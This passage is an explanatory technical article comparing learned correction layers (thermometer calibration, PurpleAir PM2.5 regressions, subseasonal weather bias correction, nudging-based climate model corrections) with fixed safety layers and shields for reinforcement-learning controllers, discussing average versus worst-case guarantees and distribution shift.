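# Learned Corrections and Fixed Safety Layers: Pairing a Learned Component with a Trusted One

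## Two ways to pair a learned component with a trusted one

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from examples or trial and error instead of rules written by an engineer. Such components can be very accurate and still fail in ways nobody predicted, so engineers often pair them with something they have better reason to trust. Two common ways to do this are to use a correction layer or a safety layer. A *correction layer* is a learned function that adjusts the output of another model, the *base model*, to bring it closer to a *trusted reference* such as careful measurements. A *safety layer* is a fixed mechanism, built from rules or physics, that can block or replace a learned component's proposed actions.

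A correction layer is a learned component placed after an ordinary one. A safety layer reverses the order, with an ordinary component placed after a learned one. The two designs look similar on a block diagram, but the order changes what anyone can claim about the result.

### Correcting an output

A glass thermometer may read 0.05 °C in crushed ice and water, where the true temperature is 0 °C. The owner can't fix the glass but can subtract 0.05 °C from readings near freezing. Cross, Miller and colleagues (2009) work through a thermometer with this error in *Maintenance, Validation, and Recalibration of Liquid-in-Glass Thermometers*. Its correction is −0.05 °C at the ice point, +0.10 °C at 50 °C, +0.22 °C at 100 °C and +0.07 °C at 150 °C, so it reads high in ice and low at the three higher temperatures. The user looks up the correction for the temperature at hand, interpolating where necessary,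 and adds it to the reading. The ice point is a good reference because any laboratory that prepares it properly can reproduce it to about 0.002 °C.

Measurement scientists have a standard definition of a correction, which is also the title of JCGM's entry *compensation for an estimated systematic effect* in the international vocabulary of metrology. The compensation can be a number to add, a factor to multiply by, or a value from a table. The additive form gives the first formula:

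corrected output = f(x) + g(x)

Here x is the input, f is the base model and g is the correction layer. For the thermometer, f(x) is the raw reading and g(x) comes from a table with four entries. Replacing the thermometer with a river simulation and the table with a neural network gives what *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology* (2025) calls additive learning. A physical model predicts the flow, a learned model predicts the difference between that prediction and the measured flow, and the final forecast is the sum of the two predictions. *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives the same sum for physical systems in general.

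The network learns to predict the gap through *training*, in which a program adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps until its error on a set of examples is low. Each example pairs an input x with a value y from the trusted reference. The network g has to predict the residual, y − f(x), which is the base model's error. A common method is to choose the g that minimizes the average of (y − f(x) − g(x))².

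The reference is the only trusted part here, and the system uses it only during training. When the system forecasts tomorrow's river flow, it has no measurement of that flow. So the formula contains a base model with known errors plus a learned estimate of those errors.

The claim that results is about averages:

average of |y − f(x) − g(x)| < average of |y − f(x)|

*Discrepancy Modeling Framework* (2022) states the aim as an inequality of this type, in which the augmented model's estimates are closer to the measurements than the original model's. In practice, engineers check the inequality over a batch of test cases. Because it only compares the two models, it does not limit how large any single error can be.

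### Overriding an action

The everyday version of a safety layer is a car that brakes for its driver. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes the mechanism: cameras and radar detect that a crash is about to happen, and the system applies the brakes if the driver has not. The rest of the time the driver drives. Put a learned controller in the driver's seat and the second formula follows:

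action = S(s, π(s))

The state s holds the facts that matter for what happens next, such as the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. The *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. In reinforcement learning, a program learns the policy by trial and error. It tries actions and receives numerical rewards from the environment, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more total reward. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this process doesn't guarantee safety. The program may take unsafe actions during training, because it has to try actions to discover their consequences, and it may still make bad choices afterwards.

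The safety layer, S, takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action that the machine carries out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the same kind of mapping, which must first keep the system safe and then stay as close as possible to what the main controller proposed. That controller can be a person. In the paper's opening example, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn in 2016, and an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

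To do this job, S needs a *specification*, a precise statement of which behaviour is allowed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats a specification as a set of permitted sequences of events. Two examples are "the water tank never drops below one litre" and "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Both are safety specifications, meaning that they require that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, and no later behaviour can repair it.

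S also needs a model of how the world responds to actions, because checking only the present state would catch danger too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. A car at speed v that can decelerate at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. A simple S would let the driver's command through if the car would still have enough room to stop afterwards, and brake fully otherwise. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 25 metres (ignoring any delay before the brakes take effect).

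Designers call S a *shield* when they compute it from a formal specification and a model of the environment, usually one with discrete states. In continuous control, where commands are quantities like thrust or steering angle, the common name is *safety filter*. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe the ideal one. It returns the proposed action unchanged whenever that action keeps the system among the states from which safety remains possible, and otherwise substitutes an action that does. The claim that results reads roughly:

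for every time step and every disturbance in the set D, the system stays out of the failure states

The disturbances include wind, motor wear and errors in the model. The claim doesn't depend on the learned policy π, which can be excellent, badly trained or random, provided the system starts in a state from which S can keep it safe. It does depend on S, the specification and the model of the environment, all of which must remain reliable while the system is running.

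According to Hsu and colleagues, a guarantee like this lists conditions under which a specified class of failures will not happen, and people who object that it promises absolute safety, which is impossible, are misreading it. Könighofer and colleagues also say that a shield's guarantee is relative to its model of the world. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield offers no protection against it. A weaker, probabilistic form guarantees only that the chance of ever failing stays below some small number δ, so a failure can occur even when every assumption is true.

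S can make two kinds of mistake: a missed detection, where it fails to act before a violation, and a *false alarm*, where it steps in when no violation was coming. The guarantee rules out missed detections, within its assumptions, but does not limit false alarms, which can also be dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press report from November 2026, mentions 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle in the road, sometimes to a complete stop in the travel lane. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, included a false-activation requirement in its braking rule for new cars. False alarms may also lead people to switch S off, which removes the guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues recount that during the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

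### Why neither claim gives the other

Suppose a base model forecasts temperature and is wrong by 2 degrees in each of 1,000 cases. Adding a correction layer reduces the error to 0.1 degrees in 999 cases but raises it to 50 degrees in the other. The average error drops from 2 degrees to about 0.15, but the corrected model now violates a specification that the base model met, that the error never exceed 10 degrees.

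A low average error limits how often large errors can occur. By Markov's inequality, an average error of 0.15 degrees means that at most 1.5% of cases can be off by 10 degrees or more. But it doesn't rule out such errors, and the limit applies only to the mix of cases that produced the average. This is a serious problem for driverless cars. Hsu and colleagues note that a system can fail systematically in certain rare conditions and still count as "statistically safe".

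Satisfying a safety specification doesn't make a system useful or accurate either. An S that answers every proposal with "stay parked" satisfies a no-collision specification for every possible policy, because a robot that never moves will never drive into anything, but the robot is useless. Less extreme cases have occurred on real roads, where, according to Hsu and colleagues, prototype self-driving cars would give up and take the off-ramp when they couldn't find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway. Similarly, a rule that clips every displayed temperature to between −50 and 150 °C guarantees that the display stays in that range, but a thermometer that reads 0.05 °C high in ice will still read 0.05 °C high.

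An average weights each case by how often it occurs, while a worst-case guarantee covers every case in a set, however rare. An engineer who wants both good average performance and a worst-case guarantee therefore needs separate evidence for each.

### Stationarity and three kinds of shift

Thermometer readings drift because the glass bulb changes volume with age and heat. Cross and colleagues show how this changes the corrections above. After a rise of 0.05 °C in the ice-point reading, the right corrections are −0.10, +0.05, +0.17 and +0.02 °C. Anyone still using the old table is off by 0.05 °C at every temperature and cannot tell from the display. Cross and colleagues therefore advise rechecking even a lightly used thermometer at the ice point every year.

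The old table depended on the *stationarity assumption*, which is that the relation learned or modelled in the past still holds when the system is in use. Every correction layer and safety layer depends on some version of this assumption. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data or dynamics a component was built on and the data or dynamics in use.

Suppose a component predicts an output y from an input x. The joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs is p(x, y) in the training data and q(x, y) in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any difference between the two. Since p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x), the difference can come from the distribution of inputs, p(x), or the distribution of correct outputs for a given input, p(y|x).

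**The inputs change.** Here q(x) differs from p(x) but p(y|x) stays the same, which is how *SHIFT15M* (2021) defines covariate shift. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers changing their habits with the seasons while fraudsters behave as before. A perfect g would still be accurate, because p(y|x) hasn't changed, but a real g is reliable only where it had examples. In the invented forecast, suppose the bad cases go from one in a thousand to one in five. The corrected model's average error rises to about 10 degrees, compared with 2 for the base model alone. The correction now makes the forecast worse on average, although its error on each kind of case is unchanged.

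**The relation between input and correct output changes.** Researchers call this concept shift or concept drift: q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). The ageing thermometer bulb and a new fraud technique are both examples. Even a g that was perfect before the change becomes wrong. *Shift Happens* describes this kind of shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relation has changed in an unknown way.

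Prior probability shift is the literature's separate term for a change in how common each outcome is, such as when fraud is much rarer in the training data than in use. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that p(y|x) can then change even if the inputs within each class are distributed as before. This is a milder problem, because anyone who knows the new proportions can correct for it with Bayes' theorem.

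A safety layer's guarantee depends on how actions change the state. Suppose the road ices over and the car can only slow down at 2 metres per second squared instead of 8. Its stopping distance at 20 metres per second rises from 25 metres to 100, so an S that still uses the old deceleration brakes 75 metres too late. The theorem behind the guarantee is still true, but its conditions are no longer met. The designer could have assumed ice from the start, but then the car would also brake 100 metres before every obstacle on dry roads, and most of those stops would be false alarms. A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on how often each state occurs, so a change in those frequencies alone doesn't weaken it.

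**The component's own actions change its inputs.** The next state depends on the action taken, so a new policy leads to a different mix of states even if the outside world stays the same. A policy that has learned to drive faster will get into high-speed situations that its slower predecessor never reached. A correction layer can also change its own inputs. The forecasting model in *Auto-differentiable data assimilation* (2026) computes each new state by adding a learned correction to a base model's prediction, both calculated from the previous state. If a user feeds each forecast back in as the next starting point, the layer's earlier corrections help produce its later inputs.

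An average error measured on data from before the layer went into use does not account for this, but a worst-case guarantee does, because it covers every policy and therefore every mix of states a policy could produce. The guarantee no longer applies if the actions change the dynamics themselves. For example, repeated emergency stops heat the brakes, and hot brakes may no longer deliver the deceleration of 8 metres per second squared that S relies on.

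## Learning a correction from a trusted reference

Weather services have an unusually good supply of examples for training a correction layer, because they can rerun today's forecasting model from starting points in earlier years. These reruns, or *hindcasts*, can provide twenty years of errors for a model that is only months old. This is one reason so many of the standard corrections come from weather forecasting.

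### Corrections that fit on one line

The simplest correction layer is a constant, the average past gap between reference and model:

corrected output = f(x) + average of past (y − f)

If a model's forecasts for early March in some town have run 2 degrees too warm on average, the correction subtracts 2 degrees from the next one. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, does this. For each place and date, the procedure takes all hindcasts from the last 20 years that fall within six days of the same calendar date, so that errors from other seasons don't affect the correction. It subtracts their average from today's forecast and adds the average measurement for the same dates.

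A constant can't fix an error that depends on the forecast itself. Suppose a model forecast 10, 20 and 30 degrees on days that turned out to be 12, 17 and 22 degrees. Its average error is 3 degrees, and subtracting that gives 7, 17 and 27, which is still 5 degrees off at both ends. A straight line does better:

corrected output = a + b·f(x)

With a = 7 and b = 0.5, the errors in this example disappear. Real data never fit exactly, so the usual method is least squares, which picks the a and b with the smallest total squared error. The solution is b = cov(f, y)/var(f) and a = mean(y) − b·mean(f). Meteorologists have used such regressions since the 1970s under the name *model output statistics*, often with several of the model's outputs as predictors.

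The slope b also shows how useful the forecast is. If past forecasts were unrelated to what happened, the covariance is zero, so b is zero and the corrected forecast is just the long-term average for the time of year, which meteorologists call *climatology*. Regression therefore pulls weak forecasts towards the average. This reduces the squared error, but it also makes the corrected forecasts vary less than real weather does, so they rarely predict extremes.

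*Quantile mapping* avoids that by matching whole distributions:

corrected output = f(x) + Q_ref(r) − Q_model(r)

Here r is the rank of today's forecast among the model's past forecasts for the same time of year, and the two Q terms are the values at that rank in the past measurements and the past forecasts. If a rainfall forecast of 30 mm is higher than 80% of the model's past forecasts, and 80% of past measurements were below 42 mm, the corrected forecast is 42 mm. In this case f(x) and Q_model(r) cancel, but they don't always cancel at the extremes, where there are few past cases to compare with. In the version that Mouatadid and colleagues tested, r can't go below 10% or above 90%, so a record-breaking forecast gets the same adjustment as one at the 90% mark. They also set negative rainfall to zero.

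The weakness of quantile mapping is that it ignores which forecast went with which measurement. Randomly shuffling the past forecasts among the dates would make them worthless, but their distribution would not change, so neither would the correction. A regression on the shuffled data would give a slope near zero.

### A regression for a cheap air sensor

The PurpleAir is an air pollution sensor that costs about $250. It estimates PM2.5, the mass of particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres in a cubic metre of air, by shining a laser through the air and measuring the scattered light. Scattered light is only a rough guide to mass, partly because particles take up water in humid air and scatter more light. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, found that raw PurpleAir readings were about 40% too high in most of the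 US. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses their correction on its public smoke map.

The trusted reference was a set of regulatory instruments standing next to the sensors. Some collect particles on a filter for 24 hours, and others are continuous monitors that regulators accept as equivalent. Barkjohn and colleagues ended up with 50 sensors at 39 sites in 16 states, and almost 12,000 daily averages. More than half of the original data came from Iowa, so they discarded many of the Iowa days to avoid a formula tuned to Iowa's air. The result is:

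PM2.5 = 0.524·PA − 0.0862·RH + 5.75

PA is the raw reading in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), and RH is the relative humidity measured by the sensor, in percent. A raw reading of 40 at 50% humidity gives 20.96 − 4.31 + 5.75, or about 22.4 µg/m³, so the correction layer g adds −17.6. For a raw reading of 300 at 40% humidity, the formula gives 159.5, which agrees with the paper's figure of 160.

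Barkjohn and colleagues fitted this formula in reverse, regressing the sensor's reading on the reference value and the humidity and then rearranging the equation to solve for PM2.5. They did this because most of the error is in the sensor, and ordinary regression assumes that the error is in the quantity being predicted. Fitting it this way also avoids the pull towards the average described above, which would make corrected readings too low on high-pollution days, when people consult the device.

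Barkjohn and colleagues also tried much more complicated formulas, with up to 16 fitted numbers. On the data used for fitting, the most complicated one had a typical error (root mean square) of 2.42 µg/m³, compared with 2.52 for the humidity formula. But when they fitted the formulas on all states but one and tested them on the remaining state, the complicated ones did no better, and their coefficients changed more depending on which data were left out. The humidity formula cut the raw sensor's typical error from 8 to 3 µg/m³, where the average concentration was 9. In states left out of the fit, it assigned 91% of days to the correct air-quality category. It did worse in Alaska, where corrected readings on some freezing winter days were more than 5 µg/m³ too low.

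Wildfire smoke was a bigger problem. Only 3.8% of the daily averages behind the formula were above 20 µg/m³, and the highest was 109. Smoke can stay above 800 µg/m³ for hours. Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke*, compared sensors with monitors during real fires and found that the relation between the two stops being a straight line above about 300 µg/m³. The raw reading rises too slowly, so the linear formula underestimates the smoke. They kept it for raw readings below 570 and fitted a curve for readings of 611 and above, with a gradual blend in between:

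PM2.5 = 0.000421·PA² + 0.392·PA + 3.44

At a raw reading of 800 and 50% humidity, the old formula gives 421 µg/m³ and the new one gives 586. California requires outdoor workers to wear respirators above 500 µg/m³, so an employer relying on the old formula would have concluded that they weren't required.

The new formula has no average bias around that limit, but that average covers only 230 hourly values between 400 and 600 µg/m³. Barkjohn and colleagues report a typical error of 89 µg/m³ for a single value in that range. Smoke also differs from fire to fire. Delp and Singer (2020), in *Wildfire Smoke Adjustment Factors for Low-Cost and Professional PM2.5 Monitors*, multiplied PurpleAir readings by 0.48 for one Californian fire, and found that the right factor varied between places and during a fire. Using one factor everywhere still reduced the bias from roughly a factor of two to 20–30%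 or less.

A correction is also valid only for the output it was fitted to. PurpleAir sensors report each measurement in two columns, one of which runs 50% higher than the other in heavy pollution. The EPA formula uses the higher column. When that column shows 300, the other shows about 200, and putting 200 into the formula at 40% humidity gives 107 µg/m³ instead of 160. The columns are easy to confuse. *Correction* (Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues, 2024) revises the EPA team's comparison with a formula used on a Canadian map, because the paper presenting that formula had named the wrong column. HabitatMap (2026) describes a similar case in a calibration report for its small AirBeam sensor, which shipped with a formula copied from an earlier model with a different enclosure. Nobody had checked the formula at scale on the new sensor.

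### From corrected numbers to corrected probabilities

*Subseasonal* forecasts cover the period two to six weeks ahead, where weather models do worst. A model computes a forecast in many small steps, and small errors in each step add up to large ones over several weeks. Some of those errors are the same every year, so a correction layer can learn them.

Mouatadid and colleagues built adaptive bias correction (ABC) for this purpose in 2022. ABC is the unweighted average of three small models. Dynamical++ subtracts the weather model's mean error over a window of past dates, which it chooses based on what has worked recently. Climatology++ doesn't use the weather model and forecasts from past measurements for the time of year. Persistence++ is a regression on the weather model's forecast, climatology and recent measurements. The team tested ABC on the contiguous US in 2018–2021 and scored it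 by the correlation between forecast and measured departures from climatology, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no skill. ECMWF's model scored 0.18–0.25 for temperature and 0.11–0.15 for precipitation. ABC raised the temperature scores by 60–90% and the precipitation scores by 40–69%. It also beat quantile mapping and a small neural network on every target.

The learned correction only reduced the average error of ECMWF's precipitation forecasts from −8.12 mm to −6.24 mm. Mouatadid and colleagues suspect that recent changes in regional climate caused part of the remaining bias.

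ABC corrects a single number, such as next month's average temperature. A forecast this far ahead should be a set of probabilities, and correcting the best guess does not directly correct the spread around it. ABC's successor, *probabilistic bias correction* (PBC), corrects the probabilities themselves. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which reuses the simple corrections above.

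Forecasting centres run their models many times with slightly different starting conditions, and the collection of runs is called an *ensemble*. PBC converts the ensemble into probabilities using four thresholds, the *quintiles*, which divide the past 20 years of weather for the same place and time of year into five equally common bins. For each threshold k, the forecast F(k) is the share of runs that fall below it. If 35 of 100 runs have a week colder than the lowest threshold, F(1) is 0.35. These probabilities are cumulative, so F(2) covers the two coldest bins. The outcome O(k) is 1 if the real week was below threshold k and 0 otherwise. A week in the middle bin is therefore (0, 0, 1, 1), and a forecaster who knows only the climatology would always forecast (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8).

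The score for one forecast is the sum of squared differences between F and O, and lower is better. To get a *skill*, Guan and colleagues add up the scores over all places and dates, giving grid cells weights according to their area, and compare the total with climatology's:

skill = 1 − (total score of the forecast) / (total score of climatology)

A skill of 0 is no better than climatology, and a negative skill is worse than having no weather model at all.

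PBC then makes two separate corrections. Debias++ is mean-error subtraction applied to a probability:

corrected F(k) = F(k) − (average past F(k) − average past O(k))

Suppose that, around this time of year, the model's average forecast for the chance of a week in the coldest bin has been 0.30, and such weeks have occurred 22% of the time. The model overstates the chance by 0.08, so Debias++ lowers today's forecast from 0.35 to 0.27. A forecast of 0.05 would become −0.03, which Debias++ raises to 0. The averages cover a window of dates around the target date in up to 20 past years, and the method picks the window's width based on performance over the last three years.

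Persistence++ is a regression, with separate weights for every grid cell and threshold:

corrected F(k) = β₀ + β₁·C(k) + β₂·O_recent(k) + β₃·O_earlier(k) + β₄·F(k)

C(k) is how often the weather fell below the threshold on the same calendar date in the past 20 years. The two O terms are the outcomes for the latest complete week and for one a few weeks earlier. With invented weights of 0.025, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.3, a climatological frequency of 0.2, a cold latest week (1) and a mild earlier one (0), today's forecast of 0.35 becomes 0.025 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.33. Where the weather model is useless, least squares can push β₄ towards zero, so that the prediction depends on the other terms. Persistence++ also differs from the plain correction layer by using the trusted reference at run time, but only for weeks that are already over.

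In some cases, the forecast given to Persistence++ has already been corrected with a method related to quantile mapping. The program counts how many runs fall below the model's own past quintiles instead of the observed ones, which cancels out the bias of a model that is always too warm. ECMWF's routine correction for probability forecasts does the same.

### Repairing impossible probabilities

Because both methods correct each threshold separately, they can produce inconsistent probabilities. For example, the forecast (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8) gives a 50% chance of falling below the second threshold but only a 40% chance of falling below the third, higher threshold. PBC repairs this with *isotonic regression*, which finds the closest sequence that never decreases. It replaces two neighbours that are in the wrong order with their average, repeating until the sequence is in order, which here gives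 (0.2, 0.45, 0.45, 0.8).

If the outcome is (0, 0, 1, 1), the score before the repair is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.69. Afterwards it is 0.04 + 0.2025 + 0.3025 + 0.04 = 0.585. Guan and colleagues point out that this step improves the score whatever the weather does. To see why, write P for the repaired forecast and |·|² for a sum of squares:

|F − O|² = |F − P|² + |P − O|² + 2(F − P)·(P − O)

The last term can't be negative. If it were, moving P slightly towards O would bring it closer to F. The moved sequence would still be in order, because P and O both are, so P would not be the closest ordered sequence to F, which contradicts how P was chosen. The repair therefore lowers the score by at least |F − P|², which is 0.005 in this example. With the outcome (0, 0, 0, 1), the score falls by exactly that amount, from 0.49 to 0.485.

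This guarantee covers every case instead of an average, which is rare for a correction layer. It doesn't assume stationarity, because it follows from the logic of cumulative probabilities and not from past data. But the guarantee is weak. On the outcome (0, 0, 1, 1), climatology scores 0.40, so the repaired forecast is still worse than no forecast. The step also changes little in practice, since Guan and colleagues found that the outputs of Debias++ and Persistence++ were usually in order already.

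The last step is to average the two corrections. In the running example, 0.27 and 0.33 average to 0.30. If the two corrections give probabilities p and q at some threshold, the squared error of their average is the average of their squared errors minus (p − q)²/4. The average is therefore always more accurate than the worse correction, unless the two have the same error, but it can be less accurate than the better one. Averaging helps most when the two corrections disagree.

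### How much the corrections helped

Guan and colleagues tested PBC on global forecasts of temperature, precipitation and air pressure for the third and fourth weeks ahead. They retrained it for every date using only data available at the time. The table gives the skill of each comparison forecast and the gain from PBC. AIFS-SUBS is ECMWF's AI model for these ranges, and PoET is a neural network that corrected ECMWF's conventional forecasts before PBC was applied.

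| Comparison forecast | Test years | Target | Skill without PBC | Gain with PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF with its routine correction | 2016–2024 | Temperature | 0.07–0.10 | 26–37% |
| ECMWF with its routine correction | 2016–2024 | Pressure | 0.06–0.11 | 16–32% |
| ECMWF with its routine correction | 2016–2024 | Precipitation | near 0 | clearly positive |
| AIFS-SUBS | 2025 | Average of all targets | 0.03 | doubled |
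| PoET | 2024 | Temperature | 0.16–0.19 | 5–7% |
| PoET | 2024 | Pressure | 0.08–0.10 | 15–23% |
| PoET | 2024 | Precipitation | 0.03–0.04 | 68–98% |

A large percentage gain in skill can mean only a small reduction in error. A skill of 0.03 means that the squared error is 3% lower than climatology's, and doubling that skill makes it 6% lower. This is a real improvement that took little effort, but such forecasts are still only slightly better than using the average for the time of year. Precipitation has the largest percentages in the table because its starting skill was so low. In absolute terms, PBC added between 0.02 and 0.04 to PoET's precipitation skill and about 0.01 to its temperature skill.

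The learned correction had higher skill than ECMWF's routine correction in 98% of grid cells for precipitation, 91–92% for temperature and 89–91% for pressure. In the remaining cells, the routine correction did at least as well.

The precipitation results also show that a correction can do harm. ECMWF's raw forecasts had a skill of 0.023, which the routine correction reduced to almost nothing and PBC tripled. Guan and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked how well the forecasts had predicted extreme rain in the regions around more than 2,400 floods from an international disaster catalogue. The raw forecasts had a skill of 0.04–0.06 on a similar scale. The routine correction brought this close to zero, and PBC raised it by 76–92%.

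On ECMWF's forecasts, PBC's Persistence++ component alone beat the routine correction on every target except pressure in the fourth week, and its Debias++ component added less. Much of the gain therefore came from combining the forecast with recent weather and climatology, not just from subtracting a known bias.

All of these tests used data from past years. Even with careful retraining, researchers working on old data can choose a design that happens to suit those years. The AI Weather Quest, a real-time competition that ECMWF started in 2025, rules this out because teams submit forecasts every week for weeks that haven't happened yet. The PBC team's entry, MicroDuet, combined corrected ECMWF and corrected PoET forecasts, and the team chose the mix for each target based on its results in 2024.

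In the first season, September to November 2025, MicroDuet came first for all three variables at both ranges, ahead of 34 teams. It also beat the models of six national and international forecasting centres, all of which had negative skill for precipitation even after routine correction. MicroDuet's precipitation skill was 0.06–0.07, two to three times that of a combination of the six models. The following season, it again came first at both ranges and was the only entry to beat the combined model on every variable.

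This is the best evidence for PBC because nobody could have tuned the entry to the answers, but it covers only 26 weeks of weather. Two of the paper's authors work at ECMWF, which runs the competition, although the rankings are public.

### Errors in the reference

Even a trusted reference has some error e, so its value is y = truth + e. Least squares moves the corrected output towards the average y for a given input, which is the average truth plus the average e. Random errors in the reference cancel out if there are enough examples, but the correction layer passes on systematic errors in full.

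The PurpleAir correction formula depends slightly on which reference instruments are used to fit it. When Barkjohn and colleagues fitted it in 2021 with only the filter instruments as reference, the coefficient on the raw reading was 0.492. With only the continuous monitors it was 0.537, and the other coefficients stayed the same. At a raw reading of 100 µg/m³, this changes the corrected value by 4.5 µg/m³. One possible cause was a type of continuous monitor that sometimes read up to 30% higher than the filters, but leaving those monitors out barely changed the coefficient (0.53), so the cause remains unclear. The filters are the gold standard, but they supplied only a fifth of the data, so Barkjohn and colleagues used both kinds of instrument and accepted the small inconsistency in exchange for more data.

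The reference becomes less reliable in heavy smoke, where the correction matters most. For the 2022 formula, Barkjohn and colleagues had to exclude one type of monitor above 35 µg/m³ because its response was no longer linear there. Regulators approve monitors after testing them in ordinary air, not smoke. Some of the remaining reference instruments were portable units without federal approval, and some were up to about 3 km from the sensors they were used to check.

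The problem is less obvious in weather. PBC's reference is ERA5, a global record of the weather since 1940 on a regular grid. Because no network of instruments covers the whole planet, ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, which combines observations with a weather model's estimate of the state of the atmosphere. A grid cell's value mostly reflects measurements near a good weather station, but depends much more on the model in remote regions with few instruments. Precipitation is especially hard to reconstruct because it can vary so much over short distances.

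PBC's use of quintiles protects it from constant biases in ERA5, because the thresholds come from ERA5 too. If ERA5 is always 1 degree too warm in some valley, the thresholds are also 1 degree too warm, and each week still lands in the right bin. The error returns if someone converts the forecast back into degrees. Quintiles don't protect against intermittent errors, such as a storm that ERA5 misses, or errors that change over the years as new instruments arrive.

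Testing won't reveal these errors if the test uses the same reference. All the PBC results above, including the flood results, measure closeness to ERA5. The competition scored forecasts against a preliminary version of ERA5. ECMWF trained AIFS-SUBS itself only on ERA5, so in that case the base model, the correction and the score all rely on the same reconstruction. If ERA5 has too little rain in some mountain range, a forecast that repeats the mistake gets a better score than one that predicts the rain correctly. Guan and colleagues note that PBC can use any other record as its target, so a country with a dense network of rain gauges could train and score it on gauge data instead.

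## Corrections that feed back into the system they correct

Correcting a rainfall forecast doesn't change the weather model that produced it, so an error in this week's correction doesn't make next week's forecast worse. Other correction layers change the state of a running system at every step, and the system computes its next state from the changed one. An error in the correction therefore carries over into later steps, which can shrink or enlarge it.

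### How errors build up

Let x(t) be the gap at step t between the state a system is in and the state it should be in. A very simple equation for this gap is:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + e

Here each step multiplies the existing gap by a, and the correction then adds an error e. With a = 0.9 and no gap at the start, the gap is e after one step, 1.9e after two and 2.71e after three. It settles at 10e, where the system removes as much error per step as the correction adds. With a = 1.02, the gap keeps growing, reaching 312e after 100 steps and about 2,570e after 200.

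The correction can also change a. It computes its output from the current state, so its error may depend on how far that state has drifted. Suppose a base model with a = 0.9 gets a correction whose error is e + 0.12·x(t). The new gap is 1.02·x(t) + e, so the correction makes a stable model unstable. A test on stored data would probably miss this. If the stored states all lie within 0.1 degrees of the reference, for example, the extra term is at most 0.012 degrees.

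Climate modellers have encountered this problem repeatedly. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, trained 90 networks to replace the detailed cloud simulations inside a climate model. Adding input variables improved results on stored data for all six network designs, but when the networks ran inside the climate model, the same change could reduce drift in one design and make another completely unstable.

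### Corrections learned from nudging

Most global climate models divide the atmosphere into cells at least 50 km wide, so a thunderstorm fits inside one cell and the model can only approximate its effects. Models with 3 km cells can represent large storms directly, but they need too much computing power to simulate more than a year or two. Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, used one simulated year from a 3 km model as the trusted reference for a model with 200 km cells.

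A correction layer needs examples of corrections to learn from, but the fine model provides only states. Kwa and colleagues got these examples by *nudging*, which meant running the coarse model for the same year and pulling it towards the fine one at every step.

nudge = (x_fine − x_coarse) / τ

The time constant τ was 3 hours, so a cell that was 0.6 degrees too cold got 0.2 degrees of warming per hour. A network then learned to predict the nudge from the state of the coarse model, using 2.8 million examples, each a column of air from the ground to the top of the atmosphere. Later runs have no fine simulation to pull towards, so the network's prediction replaces the nudge.

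This method has a built-in weakness. Nudging keeps the coarse model close to the reference, so the training data contain few of the states the model would reach if it drifted.

Kwa and colleagues first corrected temperature, humidity and the radiation reaching the ground. They trained four versions of the networks from different random starting points, and all four ran stably for 360 days. The error in the average rainfall pattern fell by 13–21%. One version also ran stably for five years. The corrected model had new biases, though, including air that was too dry over the tropical rain belt and too little extreme rain. When the team also corrected the winds, temperature errors grew within a week and the model eventually became unstable.

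### Switching the correction off in unfamiliar air

Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, kept the wind correction and added a gate, η:

dx_i/dt = f_i(X, t) + η(x_i)·g(x_i, q_i)

The left side is the rate of change of column i. The base model f_i computes its part from the whole atmosphere X. The learned correction g uses only the column itself, x_i, and three facts about it, q_i: incoming sunlight, surface elevation and latitude. The gate is 1 if the column resembles the training data and 0 otherwise. When the gate is 0, the column follows the base model alone.

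Sanford and colleagues had no examples of unfamiliar columns, so the gate had to learn from familiar ones only. They used a *one-class support vector machine*, which gives each column a score:

score(x) = sum over j of α_j·exp(−γ·|x − x_j|²)

The x_j are a few training columns that the method selects, fewer than 300 here, and the α_j are their weights. Each exponential is close to 1 when x is very similar to x_j and close to 0 when the two are very different. The gate is open when the score is at least ν, which the team set to the lowest score of any training column.

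They also tried a simpler *min-max* gate, which stores the highest and lowest training temperature at each altitude and closes if any temperature falls outside the range for its altitude. It can't detect an odd combination of temperatures that are each within range, such as a very warm layer directly above a very cold one.

The table compares seven simulations with the fine model. Temperature is for air about 1.5 km up, and both errors are root mean square errors of the time average.

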